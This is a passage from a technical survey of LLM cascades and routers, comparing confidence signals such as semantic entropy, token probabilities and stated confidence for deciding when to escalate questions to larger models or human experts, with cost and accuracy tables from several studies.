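The best rule depends on *p*₂, which the system can't observe without calling the large model. Most cascades ignore *p*₂ and escalate the questions on which the small model is least confident. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this works as well as the best rule if the questions with the lowest *p*₁ are also those with the largest gain, *p*₂ − *p*₁. This holds, for example, when the large model is equally likely to be right on every question, because the gain then depends only on *p*₁. The two questions above don't meet this condition. A cascade based on confidence would escalate the one with *p*₁ = 0.3 first, although the other would gain more than three times as much.

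Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which they expected confidence to fail, all with image classifiers. In the first, the larger model was a specialist trained on every dog photograph in ImageNet but only a fraction of the rest. When that fraction was 100%, confidence worked about as well as a rule that could use both models. At 4% or 2%, confidence did clearly worse, because the specialist received many photographs of things other than dogs that the small model was unsure about.

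In the second situation, noisy labels, the researchers gave random labels to all the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Neither model could learn those classes, so the small model had low confidence on them and the larger one did no better. Escalating these images wasted calls, as did escalating the 100 hopeless questions in the worked example.

The third was distribution shift. Both models were trained on 500 images from each common class and 50 from each rare one, then tested on equal numbers of each. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the small model's confidence did not directly reflect this.

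Their remedy is to predict the gain from calling the large model. They run both models on examples with known answers and record 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small one is, and 0 otherwise. They then train a small network to predict this number from the small model's probabilities, so the system can estimate the gain without calling the large model. The learned rules worked better than confidence in all three situations, but made little difference when the larger model was a good generalist. But when the dog specialist had also been trained on 8% of the other photographs, its advantage was harder to predict, and a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units fitted its training examples well but failed on new ones.

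A slower model can even be worse across a whole task. *EpiArb* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) paired a fast classifier with a language model that writes out its reasoning. On a phishing test, the slower model was 23.7 percentage points less accurate, so a cascade would probably have done better not to escalate any doubtful cases. The slower model was stronger on computer-generated audit questions, and escalating 20% of them brought accuracy to 98.3%, within half a percentage point of using the slower model every time. That system compared the classifier's final choice with the evidence its internal components had gathered for each option, and sometimes corrected the answer without escalating.

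### Scoring long answers

Unlike a classifier, which gives its answer a single probability, a language model gives a probability to each token, and the probability of the whole answer is their product. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and a fifty-token answer 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08. Systems usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order. A cascade that uses this sum will escalate the question with the longer answer first, even though the small model gave every token in both answers the same probability.

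Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found that the longest translations from a small FLAN-T5 model, an instruction-following model from Google, often repeated themselves, so they were good candidates for escalation. But summing the log probabilities of a translation's tokens put too much weight on length, while averaging them overcorrected and escalated too many short translations. This may be because the model tended to be least sure of its first few tokens, and a short translation has few later tokens to raise its average.

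An average can also hide one low-confidence token among many high-confidence ones, just as perplexity missed short lies in MOOD's long conversations. In an answer about who wrote a book, the author's name may be the only part that matters.

Gupta and colleagues therefore tried quantiles of the token probabilities, such as the lowest probability in the answer or the value that 80% of them fall below. They also trained a network to predict the benefit of escalation from many quantiles, along with the sum and the average. The table shows how much each score improved answer quality over random escalation between two sizes of FLAN-T5, averaged over all escalation rates.

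| Test | Sum | Average | Lowest token | 80% quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | −13.1% | +3.6% | −13.1% | +2.4% | +15.5% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6% | −0.3% | −2.0% | +7.3% | +10.4% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +7.1% | −9.7% | +5.2% |
| French–English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +2.8% | +2.2% | +3.0% |

Each fixed score did worse than random escalation on at least one of these tests. The learned rule was the most consistent, though the plain sum beat it on Swahili. The learned rule's 15.5% improvement on trivia looks large because the models answered few of those questions correctly. It raised average accuracy from about 8.4% to 9.7%.

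Adding activations from the first decoder layer of the large model helped further, mainly on classification. On one hard set of sentence pairs, the improvement over random escalation rose from 6.6% to 12.5%. But the system then has to run part of the large model on every question, which saves less computation.

### Comparing several small models' answers

Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models and aren't directly comparable between models. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) describes a cascade that uses only the text of the answers to decide when to call a large model. Several small models, usually three, answer the same question, and each answer's score is its average similarity to the others. The system returns the highest-scoring answer if its score is high enough, and otherwise calls the large model.

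Suppose answers A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.6, and B and C 0.5. Averaging each answer's similarity to the other two gives A a score of 0.75, B 0.70 and C 0.55. With a threshold of 0.7, the system returns A. It can measure similarity by counting shared words or by comparing meaning with a trained network. The trained network worked better for translation.

The large model was Llama 3.1 70B, and the small ones had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the large model alone with cascades that used 40% of its computation. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ between tasks.

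| Task | Agreement cascade | Best token-probability cascade | 70B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| French–English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| News summaries | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| Trivia questions | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

The cascade matched or beat the 70B model on two tasks, came close on summaries and fell well short on trivia. Most trivia answers are one to three tokens long, and the small models often gave different wrong answers, so their disagreement was a poor guide to which questions to escalate. Running several small models probably hurt as well. Judging by parameter counts, the three used for trivia took about 27% of the large model's computation, which left enough to escalate only about 13% of questions. The token-probability cascade ran a single small model and could escalate roughly twice as many.

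Its advantage over token probabilities on the other tasks was small, and Soiffer and colleagues chose the best cascade of each kind for each task after comparing the results. The summary scores are also a rough guide. FLAN-T5, which has under a billion parameters, scored so far above the 70B model on the same measure that the researchers left it out of the summary cascades.

A weak model can still be useful for comparison. In one test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote all the small-model translations, and a model with 0.5 billion supplied second versions only for comparison. Disagreement between the two versions was a better guide to when to escalate than the first model's token probabilities.

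The cascade also reached 98% of the 70B model's quality with 60% less delay on SQuAD and 39% less on summaries. Those figures assume that the small models run at the same time on separate processors. If they run one after another, much of the time saving disappears. Soiffer and colleagues expect the method to fail on program code, where two snippets can look nearly identical even though only one of them runs.

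### Adding a third model

Chen and colleagues gave FrugalGPT three stages without testing whether two would have been enough. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) tested this with eight models, nine scores, and five sets of questions on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half the questions to choose the models and thresholds by search, and the other half to measure accuracy.

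Cascades of two models beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing three, four or five models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points.

Part of the trouble is overfitting. A longer cascade has more settings to tune, and the search often chose three models because they did better on the questions used for tuning. But even when Bouchard chose and tested the cascades on the same questions, so that overfitting could not hurt the result, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget.

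Poor thresholds were not the cause either, since the search used to set them came within 0.12 points of an exhaustive search on new questions. The search relied on the fact that, in the best three-model cascade, the last unit of budget used at each threshold adds the same amount of accuracy. If extra escalations from the first model added 2 right answers per 100 units and those from the second added only 1, moving some of the budget from the second threshold to the first would raise accuracy without increasing the total budget.

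The quality of the scores mattered more. Bouchard replaced the real scores, which had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 in the two-model cascades, with simulated ones that had an AUROC of 0.9 for predicting whether the current model was right. With the simulated scores, adding a third model gained 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five sets. The gains vanished when the simulated scores also reflected how hard a question was for every model, even though the AUROC was still 0.9. A cascade using such scores escalates many questions that the next model also gets wrong, so a high AUROC for the small model's errors does not guarantee that escalation will help.

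All of this applies to averages over many budgets, so a developer with one fixed budget may still find a three-model cascade that beats the best pair.

### Ending with a person

A cascade can also end with a person, who answers the questions that the models can't. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, began with a reasoning model that refers its doubtful answers to an expert. They chose which answers to refer by the length of the model's reasoning, because these models tend to write more on questions they get wrong. They tested this on 500 of the hardest problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset. Referring the 7.5% of problems with the longest reasoning cut the error rate of Qwen3, an Alibaba model, from about 3% to under 1% on the rest. For DeepSeek R1, referring up to 20% cut the error rate from 5.8% to 3%. Reasoning length did not help with OpenAI's o3.

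The reasoning models were also slow. R1 took 90 seconds per problem on average, so Zellinger and Thomson had a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, try each problem first. Llama took 12 seconds and cost less than a twentieth as much, but got 31% of the problems wrong. After answering, Llama estimates the probability that its answer is right. The system returns the answer if this estimate is above an upper threshold and passes the problem to R1 if it is between the upper threshold and a lower one. If the estimate is below the lower threshold, the system sends the problem straight to the person, which is the "failing fast" of the title.

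The table shows the results with R1. Accuracy counts only the problems that the models kept, averaged over referral rates from 0% to 20%.

| Share handled without R1 | Accuracy | Change in average time | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | | |
| 50% | 93% | −26% | −36% |
| 60% | 91% | −37% | −46% |
| 75% | 85% | −55% | −64% |

The headline savings of about 40% in time and 50% in cost come from the 60% row. Accuracy in that row stays above 90%, but the average error rate more than doubles, from about 4% to 9%, which is a large increase for a system meant for work that needs very few errors. The 50% row is a better compromise. If the person handles 15% to 20% of the problems, the error rate on the rest falls below that of R1 working alone.

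#### Latency drag

The time saved was less than a simple calculation predicts. If R1 receives 40% of the problems and takes its usual time over them, the average should be

12.4 + 0.4 × 89.7 = 48.3 seconds,

which is 46% less than R1 alone. The actual reduction was 36.5%, which implies that R1 spent about 111 seconds on each problem it received.

The problems that are easy for Llama are mostly ones that R1 would have finished quickly, so removing them leaves R1 with problems that take it longer on average. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag. Sending the hardest problems straight to the person also removes some of the slowest ones, but not enough to offset this increase. Average cost rises in the same way when a model is priced by the token, so *c*₂ in the formula *c*₁ + *D* × *c*₂ has to be the large model's average cost on escalated questions, which may be well above its average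 over all questions.

The experiments also assumed that the human expert answers instantly and never makes mistakes. Real experts have other work to do, and they make more mistakes on hard problems. An expert who gets 98% of all problems right might get only 85% right when two models have already abstained. Zellinger and Thomson suggest choosing experts by testing them only on problems of that kind. They prefer this to training the model around a particular expert's strengths, which they consider impractical for a very large model that most users can reach only through its developer's interface.

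#### Separate thresholds for escalation and abstention

The failing-fast system uses one confidence estimate to choose between the larger model and the person. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) uses two numbers, passing a question to the larger model when confidence is low and to a person when uncertainty is high.

To compute the confidence and uncertainty, the system asks a model whether the proposed answer is correct, then turns the probabilities of the replies YES and NO into a raw score, much as Self-REF does with its two confidence tokens. A Bayesian logistic regression, fitted to 100 calibration questions with known answers, converts the raw score into a distribution of plausible values for the probability that the answer is right. The mean of that distribution is the confidence, and its standard deviation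 is the uncertainty. An answer with a confidence of 0.6 might have an uncertainty of 0.02 if the calibration data allow a precise estimate, or 0.1 if they don't.

If the small model's uncertainty is too high, the question goes straight to the person. Otherwise the system returns the small model's answer if its confidence is high enough, and calls the large model if it isn't. The system then checks only the uncertainty of the large model's answer. An answer with a confidence of 0.4 and very little uncertainty would therefore reach the user, although it is more likely wrong than right. A confidence threshold for the large model would prevent this.

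Either model can check the small model's answer. Fanconi and van der Schaar count cost as the model's size in billions of parameters, multiplied by the number of input tokens plus five times the number of output tokens. For a 100-token question and a 200-token answer, a small model with 1 billion parameters costs 1 × (100 + 5 × 200) = 1,100 units, and a large model with 8 billion costs 8,800. To check the small model's answer, the large model reads 300 tokens and writes one, which costs 8 × (300 + 5) = 2,440. That is much less than the cost of answering, but the system incurs it on every question, so the cascade costs less than always using the large model only if it escalates fewer than about 60% of questions.

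They tested this design with Llama models of these two sizes on multiple-choice questions. The table shows how much more accuracy each extra unit of cost added than it would have if the large model had answered every question. Zero means no advantage, and the ranges are standard errors.

| Test | Small model checks | Large model checks |
|---|---|---|
| School science, easier (ARC-Easy) | −4% ± 17 | +118% ± 16 |
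| School science, harder (ARC-Challenge) | −5% ± 12 | +38% ± 14 |
| US medical exams (MedQA) | −14% ± 9 | +6% ± 10 |
| Indian medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | −5% ± 9 | −4% ± 9 |

Checks by the larger model helped a lot on school science questions. On the medical questions, neither kind of check showed a clear advantage, so the cascade worked best on the questions where mistakes matter least. Both models were very small, and a larger pair might do better on medicine. A later version, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (2025), added MMLU and reported that the cascade beat single models in most cases.

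A cascade can also pass a question on too early because a model is unsure of its answer. *CascadeDebate*, by Chang, Kwon and colleagues, has several lightweight agents at the same stage discuss an uncertain question before the system passes it to a more expensive model or an expert.

Fanconi and van der Schaar also let the system adjust its thresholds during use. After each referral it receives the right answer, then moves the thresholds to reduce

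P(wrong answer returned) + λ_c × average cost + λ_a × P(referral).

They set λ_a to 0.1, so a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, and λ_c to 0.00001. Across 1,000 questions, the cascade had a lower total on this measure than either model alone on the two science tests and MedMCQA, but not clearly on MedQA.

The cost formula underprices a person relative to the large model. The large model's 200-token answer in the example above would add 0.088 to the total, almost as much as a referral to a person, but a real doctor costs far more than a call to a model with 8 billion parameters. The system also learns the right answer only to questions it referred, so it gets no correction when it returns a wrong answer with high confidence and low uncertainty. To catch those errors, someone would have to check a sample of the models' own answers.

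## Testing whether a confidence signal predicts that escalation will help

A signal that finds a small model's mistakes is useful for escalation only if the larger model would avoid them. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested one such signal on three sets of questions. It worked on the first set and seemed to work equally well on the second, but there a simple rule based on the size of the sums matched it. On the third, neither model knew most of the answers. They also found that collecting the signal can cost more than calling the large model every time.

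### Semantic entropy

The signal was semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch arbitrary wrong answers. A model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its token choices, and the score is high if the answers differ in meaning. Soiffer and colleagues' cascade also relied on agreement, but between different models.

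Pishehvar and colleagues usually draw ten answers from the small model and extract the final answer from each. A separate network then judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other. If a share *p*_c of the *k* answers falls in cluster *c*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*_c log *p*_c.

Dividing by log *k* puts the score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model answers a question about pencils ten times, giving 72 six times, 18 three times and 66 once. The entropy is

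−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90,

and 0.90 / ln 10 = 0.39. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would escalate the question. With a threshold of 0.5, it would return 72, the answer from the largest cluster. Ten identical answers score 0 and ten different ones score 1. A model that answers 18 all ten times also scores 0, however wrong 18 may be.

Extracting the final answer before measuring entropy matters. When the researchers compared full replies about the capital of Australia, several named Canberra but added different invented details. Those replies did not imply one another, so the entropy was near its maximum even though the model had nearly always given the same answer.

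### Wrong answers and fixable answers

A small-model error is fixable if the large model would get the question right. The chances below are invented, and the last column assumes that the two models' errors are independent within each level of difficulty.

| Question | Small model right | Large model right | Small model wrong | Fixable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 5% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 80% | 70% | 56% |
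| Hard | 2% | 10% | 98% | 10% |

The small model makes more errors as questions get harder, but the errors that escalation can fix are most common at medium difficulty, because the large model often fails on the hard questions too. A signal that perfectly ranked questions by the small model's chance of error would therefore send the hard questions to the large model first, even though escalation would fix only one in ten of them.

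The same peak appears when models judge other models' answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a cheap "decision model" that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. JEV scored 99.8% on items that 13 other LLM judges all got right. The accuracy gap between JEV and GPT-6 therefore came from items of middling difficulty.

### Results on school mathematics

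Pishehvar and colleagues got their best result on 250 problems from GSM8K, using Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The published accuracies imply these counts:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

Entropy identified the small model's 157 errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but the 50 fixable ones with an AUROC of only 0.734. On a second sample of 150 problems, the figures were 0.863 and 0.648.

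The signal still improved routing. Escalating the 56% of problems with the highest entropy gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random. Routing by entropy also beat using the large model alone, which scored 48.4%, because the small model still answered most of the 22 problems that only it got right.

The published rates also show the results for the roughly 141 escalated problems. The large model corrected a wrong answer from the small model on 45 and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 6. Both models were right on another 13, and both were wrong on the remaining 77, more than half of the total.

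A random 141 problems would have included about 89 small-model errors. The 141 chosen using the signal included 122, or 33 more. But they also included 83 large-model errors instead of about 73, which cancelled 10 of those 33. The net gain of 23 problems is the nine-point improvement over random escalation. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gives a general theorem for this calculation and describes the overlap with large-model errors as much the smaller effect in practice, though here it cancelled nearly a third of the benefit.

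### The difficulty baseline

The second set contained invented arithmetic problems, such as long chains of additions. Entropy predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs on the same 96 problems. Pishehvar and colleagues had accepted this kind of result as a success. Then they scored each problem by its number of digits times its number of operations, which a program can compute from the question without calling a model. This rule had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830.

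They call this check a difficulty baseline. Two runs on identical problems differed by 0.037 just because the model's sampled answers changed, so they treat gaps below about 0.04 as noise. By that standard, the rule and the entropy were tied, and the ten samples gave no measurable benefit.

On GSM8K, the number of calculation lines in the official solution, used as a measure of difficulty, predicted small-model errors with an AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.871 for entropy. No router could use this baseline, because counting the lines requires having the solution. That makes entropy's lead more impressive, since entropy was distinguishing between problems that take the same number of steps.

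Fixable errors are most common on problems of medium difficulty, so a baseline that ranks the hardest problems first is a poor test for them. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore built a second version, which scores each problem by the share of other, similarly difficult problems that escalation would fix. It did no better than guessing on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.499, perhaps because the number of solution lines is a weak predictor of which problems the models can solve.

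The arithmetic tests did not include this second version, although it would have been most useful there. In those tests, entropy's AUROCs for fixable errors were 0.613 and 0.666, compared with 0.563 and 0.559 for the simple rule. The tie on small-model errors is convincing, but it remains unclear whether entropy added any information about the value of escalation.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, applied a similar check to the choice between 14 models. On 29 of 294 questions, the best single model was wrong and another model was right, in both of two identical runs. A fixed table that assigned one model to each type of task, such as coding or mathematics, corrected 21 of the 29. Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so 21 is optimistic, but a learned router would have had little left to improve. Repeating the run changed 5.37% of the individual scores.

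### Oracle headroom

Before testing a signal, a researcher can check how much a perfect one would improve accuracy. A perfect signal, or oracle, always chooses a model that answers correctly, if there is one. It would beat always using the large model by the share of questions that only the small model gets right. Pishehvar and colleagues call this difference the oracle headroom. It was 8.8 percentage points on GSM8K but only 2.1 on the arithmetic problems.

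In pilot samples from PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, the large model answered 28% correctly and the small one 12%. The small model never succeeded where the large one failed. Both were wrong on 72%, mostly because neither knew the fact, so a search tool would have helped more than a larger model. The researchers stopped after the pilot and did not score semantic entropy on PopQA.

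But zero headroom rules out only a gain in accuracy over the large model. On PopQA, a perfect router could have matched the large model's 28% accuracy while calling it for just 16% of questions. The headroom check would miss this large opportunity to save money.

Headroom can also come from luck. When Pishehvar and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on the same problems with new samples, the headroom rose from 8.8 to 11.2 points. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) studied five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in their random training seed. An oracle choosing between them seemed to gain 0.113 on the paper's measure of reliability, but sampling noise alone could produce 0.096 of that.

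Routers may be unable to close the gap with an oracle that always picks the best model for each question, even when that gap is real. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks, and the best trailed the oracle by roughly 10 to 30 points. Noise explained little of this gap, since 93% of it remained on one benchmark when they judged each model by the majority of ten samples. The routers had mostly learned which models were strong overall, and a simple method that copies the best choice for similar past questions ranked first or second on every benchmark. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's attempted answer, which is closer to the information a cascade already uses.

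### The cost of sampling

Semantic entropy needs several answers from the small model before the system can decide anything. Let a small-model call cost 1 unit and a large-model call cost γ. If the system draws *k* samples and escalates a share *r* of questions, it costs *k* + *r*γ per question. Always using the large model costs γ. The router is cheaper when

*k* + *r*γ < γ, which rearranges to γ > *k* / (1 − *r*).

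With ten samples from the small model per input, routing is cheaper than always using the large model only if the large model costs more than 10/0.9 = 11.1 times as much per call at a 10% escalation rate, or more than 10/0.7 = 14.3 times as much at 30%.

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026), a study of grading at the education non-profit Khan Academy, estimates the cost per grading decision for three pairs of commercial models. The table shows the highest escalation rate at which sampling would still be cheaper than always using the large model, both for these pairs and for two Gemma pairs. For the Gemma pairs, it uses the ratio of parameter counts as a proxy for cost.

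| Small and large model | Cost ratio | Limit with ten samples | Limit with five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | never cheaper | 14% |
| Gemma 3 1B and 12B | 12 | 17% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | 14.3 | 30% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 56% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 270M and 12B | 44 | 77% | 89% |

These limits are rough. Samples of the same question share a prompt, so ten of them may cost less than ten separate calls.

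The GSM8K test used the second pair. At its best escalation rate, 56%, the router cost 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per problem, 39% more than the large model alone. At a 17% escalation rate, the router cost about the same as the large model, but its accuracy was 42.4%, six points lower.

This changes the meaning of the nine-point gain, which Pishehvar and colleagues describe as a gain "at matched cost". They included the cost of ten samples in random escalation too, but a system that escalates at random needs only one answer from the small model, which brings its total to about 7.7 units. (Its accuracy would be somewhat lower, because the majority answer from ten samples is better than a single answer.) The two policies therefore had the same escalation rate but different costs. Calling the large model every time would cost less than 16.7 units, so the relevant gain is the 4.4 points over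 the large model.

Drawing fewer samples largely solves the problem. Entropy predicted the small model's errors as well with five samples as with ten (AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.862), but with three the AUROC fell to 0.791. With five samples, escalating 55% of problems gave 52.0% accuracy for 11.6 units. Adding token probabilities to the score and escalating 40% gave 50.8% for 9.8 units, which is 2.4 points more accurate than the large model and takes 18% fewer units. But that accuracy gain is six problems out of 250, and the researchers picked these settings after seeing the results.

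### Looking up similar past questions

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried to avoid live sampling. They ran both models on a set of questions in advance and stored the results. For each new question, the system finds the most similar stored questions and uses their results to predict what will happen, giving closer matches more weight. This replaces the ten samples with one comparison that takes little compute.

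On the arithmetic problems, the votes predicted the large model's success with an AUROC of 0.908. The researchers suspected that the votes were again measuring difficulty. They checked whether a problem's nearest neighbours also predicted its difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual difficulty. Problems with similar wording had similar numbers of digits and operations.

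They expected the method to fail on GSM8K, where difficulty depends more on the solution than on the wording. The correlation there was 0.23, and the AUROC fell to 0.518, barely better than guessing. Retrieval predicted small-model errors with an AUROC of 0.607. At a 56% escalation rate it would cost 6.8 units per problem, well below the large model's 12, but the researchers report no accuracy for a router that uses it. At its default threshold, 73% of its escalation decisions were correct, compared with 80% if it had never escalated.

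A small network that predicts fixable errors from the small model's activations, much like the learned rules of Jitkrittum and colleagues, was more successful. On another set of arithmetic problems, it raised the AUROC for fixable errors from 0.733 to 0.895. The test set had only 26 problems, and the comparison of several versions on it had no difficulty baseline, so this is at most a promising lead.

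### Token entropy in very small models

Token probabilities take less compute to obtain than repeated samples, but they may carry no information about whether an answer is right. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with at most 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It averaged below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and model pair, and was about the same for right and wrong answers.

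Repeated samples varied much more. One model chose D with a token entropy of zero on a question whose correct answer was B, but its five samples were D, A, B, D and C. The system escalated the question and the larger model answered B.

These two measurements are hard to reconcile, since a model almost certain of D should not give four different letters in five attempts. The five samples typically used about 128 tokens each, the maximum length, while the single answers were often much shorter. The two scores may therefore describe different kinds of reply, and token entropy might have been more informative on the longer replies.

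Using semantic entropy to decide which questions a model with 360 million parameters should pass to Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini raised accuracy by an average of 26 points. Mudgal did not compare this with random escalation. On one dataset the system escalated 80% of questions, so much of the gain may come from using a better model most of the time. Each test had only 20 to 50 questions.

Semantic entropy failed for Gemma 3 1B, which gave the same wrong answers repeatedly, and accuracy fell by an average of 3 points. Yet the same small model produced the best result in the Cisco study, where it wrote out its working on mathematics problems, which probably gave its samples more chances to diverge. A signal's usefulness can therefore change with the task and the prompt, even for the same model.

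### Stated confidence in grading

Burleigh asked small models to grade students' explanations of their mathematics and to state a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply. Including the confidence adds almost nothing to the cost. The test covered 2,100 yes-or-no decisions, each also made by three human experts. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts' majority beyond chance (1 is perfect).

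| Model family | AUROC of confidence | Share escalated | Kappa, small model | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The Claude cascade cost 76% less than using the large model for everything. Escalation also helped on the 139 decisions that Claude Haiku passed to the large model, raising kappa from Haiku's 0.211 to the large model's 0.471.

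Burleigh's results don't fully support the conclusion that the quality of the confidence signal determines whether a cascade works. Burleigh bases this on the finding that only the Gemini cascade was detectably worse than its large model. But the 95% interval for the Claude cascade's difference from its large model ran from a 0.039 loss to a 0.005 gain. Haiku alone was only 0.036 behind, which is inside that interval, so the test could hardly distinguish the cascade from never escalating. The Gemini cascade also closed more of the gap between its two models, about 60% compared with about half for the Claude cascade. The clearer problem with Gemini's confidence signal was that it took only three values, which left few thresholds to choose from.

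All three signals were much weaker on the 213 decisions that divided the experts, with AUROCs of 0.620, 0.595 and 0.512. The majority verdict is doubtful in those cases, so low confidence may be appropriate. Burleigh notes that the models might just be less confident about longer conversations, but the study did not include a difficulty baseline. Conversation length would have been an easy baseline to use.

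*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) tested another cheap signal, which was how much a small judge's scores varied when it graded the same reply repeatedly. This signal did worse, predicting the judge's errors with an AUROC of 0.60, and the paper recommends none of the three escalation methods built on it.

### When the next model makes the same mistakes

In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of escalation failing. They used JEV and four other decision models to find several kinds of error in text. Their cascades started with the most accurate model for each kind of error and passed its least confident verdicts to the next most accurate model, which they hoped would make different mistakes.

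For factual contradictions, the cascade raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faulty and sound texts) by 3.3 points over the best single model. It also gained about 2 points on fabricated facts and on claims that conflicted with a supplied source. For texts that contradicted themselves, every escalation rate tested made the result worse.

Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 for detecting a model's own errors on both factual contradictions and self-contradictions, so it does not explain the difference. But on self-contradictions the next model was 4 points weaker than the first, and the models tended to fail on the same texts. The errors of the best model and each of the others overlapped by 51% to 57%, measured as shared errors divided by all errors that either model made.

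Escalating from JEV to a stronger judge, GPT-6, worked better. Li and colleagues fixed a confidence threshold in advance, then tested it on 1,610 pairs of answers. The cascade escalated 31% of the pairs and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. On two new kinds of task, where JEV was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. JEV's confidence also predicted its errors less reliably when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one, with AUROC falling from 0.84 to 0.76.

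### RouteBench and unfamiliar tasks

Distribution shift can weaken any of these signals. *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteBench, a benchmark for routers that choose between a quick LLM answer and a slow agent with tools. Its questions come from MMLU and from GAIA, a set of tasks that often require web searches. The paper's router, BoundaryRouter, stores both systems' answers and response times for a set of earlier questions, but not which answers were right. For a new question, it retrieves similar cases, and an LLM compares them using written criteria.

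With GPT-5 making the decisions, BoundaryRouter scored 0.83 on the basic questions, 0.81 on reworded versions and 0.61 on a set described as out-of-domain. The score averages F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, over both systems and both sources. The drop may be weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks than it seems. The basic questions are stored in the router's memory, so it can look up each one during the first test. The "out-of-domain" questions come from the same two benchmarks, on different topics.

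The scoring also fails to distinguish errors that escalation can fix from those it can't. If both systems get a question wrong, RouteBench counts the agent as the correct choice, so a router earns credit for making an expensive call even though the answer is still wrong.

Accuracy and time are easier to interpret. On the out-of-domain set, the LLM alone got 64% right in 5 seconds per question, the agent 87% in 232 seconds and BoundaryRouter 77% in 92 seconds. Sending randomly chosen questions to the agent, with the same average time as BoundaryRouter, would get about 73% right. Sending every GAIA question to the agent and every MMLU question to the LLM would get about 79% right in 138 seconds. BoundaryRouter therefore learned more than which source each question came from, but its advantage over these simple rules was small.

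### Which signals passed which tests

Raising accuracy means beating random escalation in the Cisco study and beating the first model alone in the other two.

| Signal and task | AUROC for errors | Beat a difficulty baseline? | Did escalation raise accuracy? | Cheaper than the large model alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, GSM8K | 0.87 | yes | yes | with five samples, not ten |
| Semantic entropy, arithmetic | 0.83–0.87 | no | yes | only if the large model costs over 33 times as much |
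| Retrieval, GSM8K | 0.61 | no | not reported | yes |
| Stated confidence, grading (Claude) | 0.86 | not tested | slightly | yes |
| Label probabilities, factual contradictions | 0.70 | not tested | yes | yes |
| Label probabilities, self-contradictions | 0.70 | not tested | no | yes, but less accurate |

Semantic entropy on GSM8K is the only signal here known to add information beyond difficulty. The untested entries may not add any, even if their AUROC is high. Entropy's AUROC was about as high on the arithmetic problems as on GSM8K, and only the baseline showed that a count of digits and operations could replace entropy on the arithmetic problems.

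## Learning to defer to a clinician: the CoDoC system

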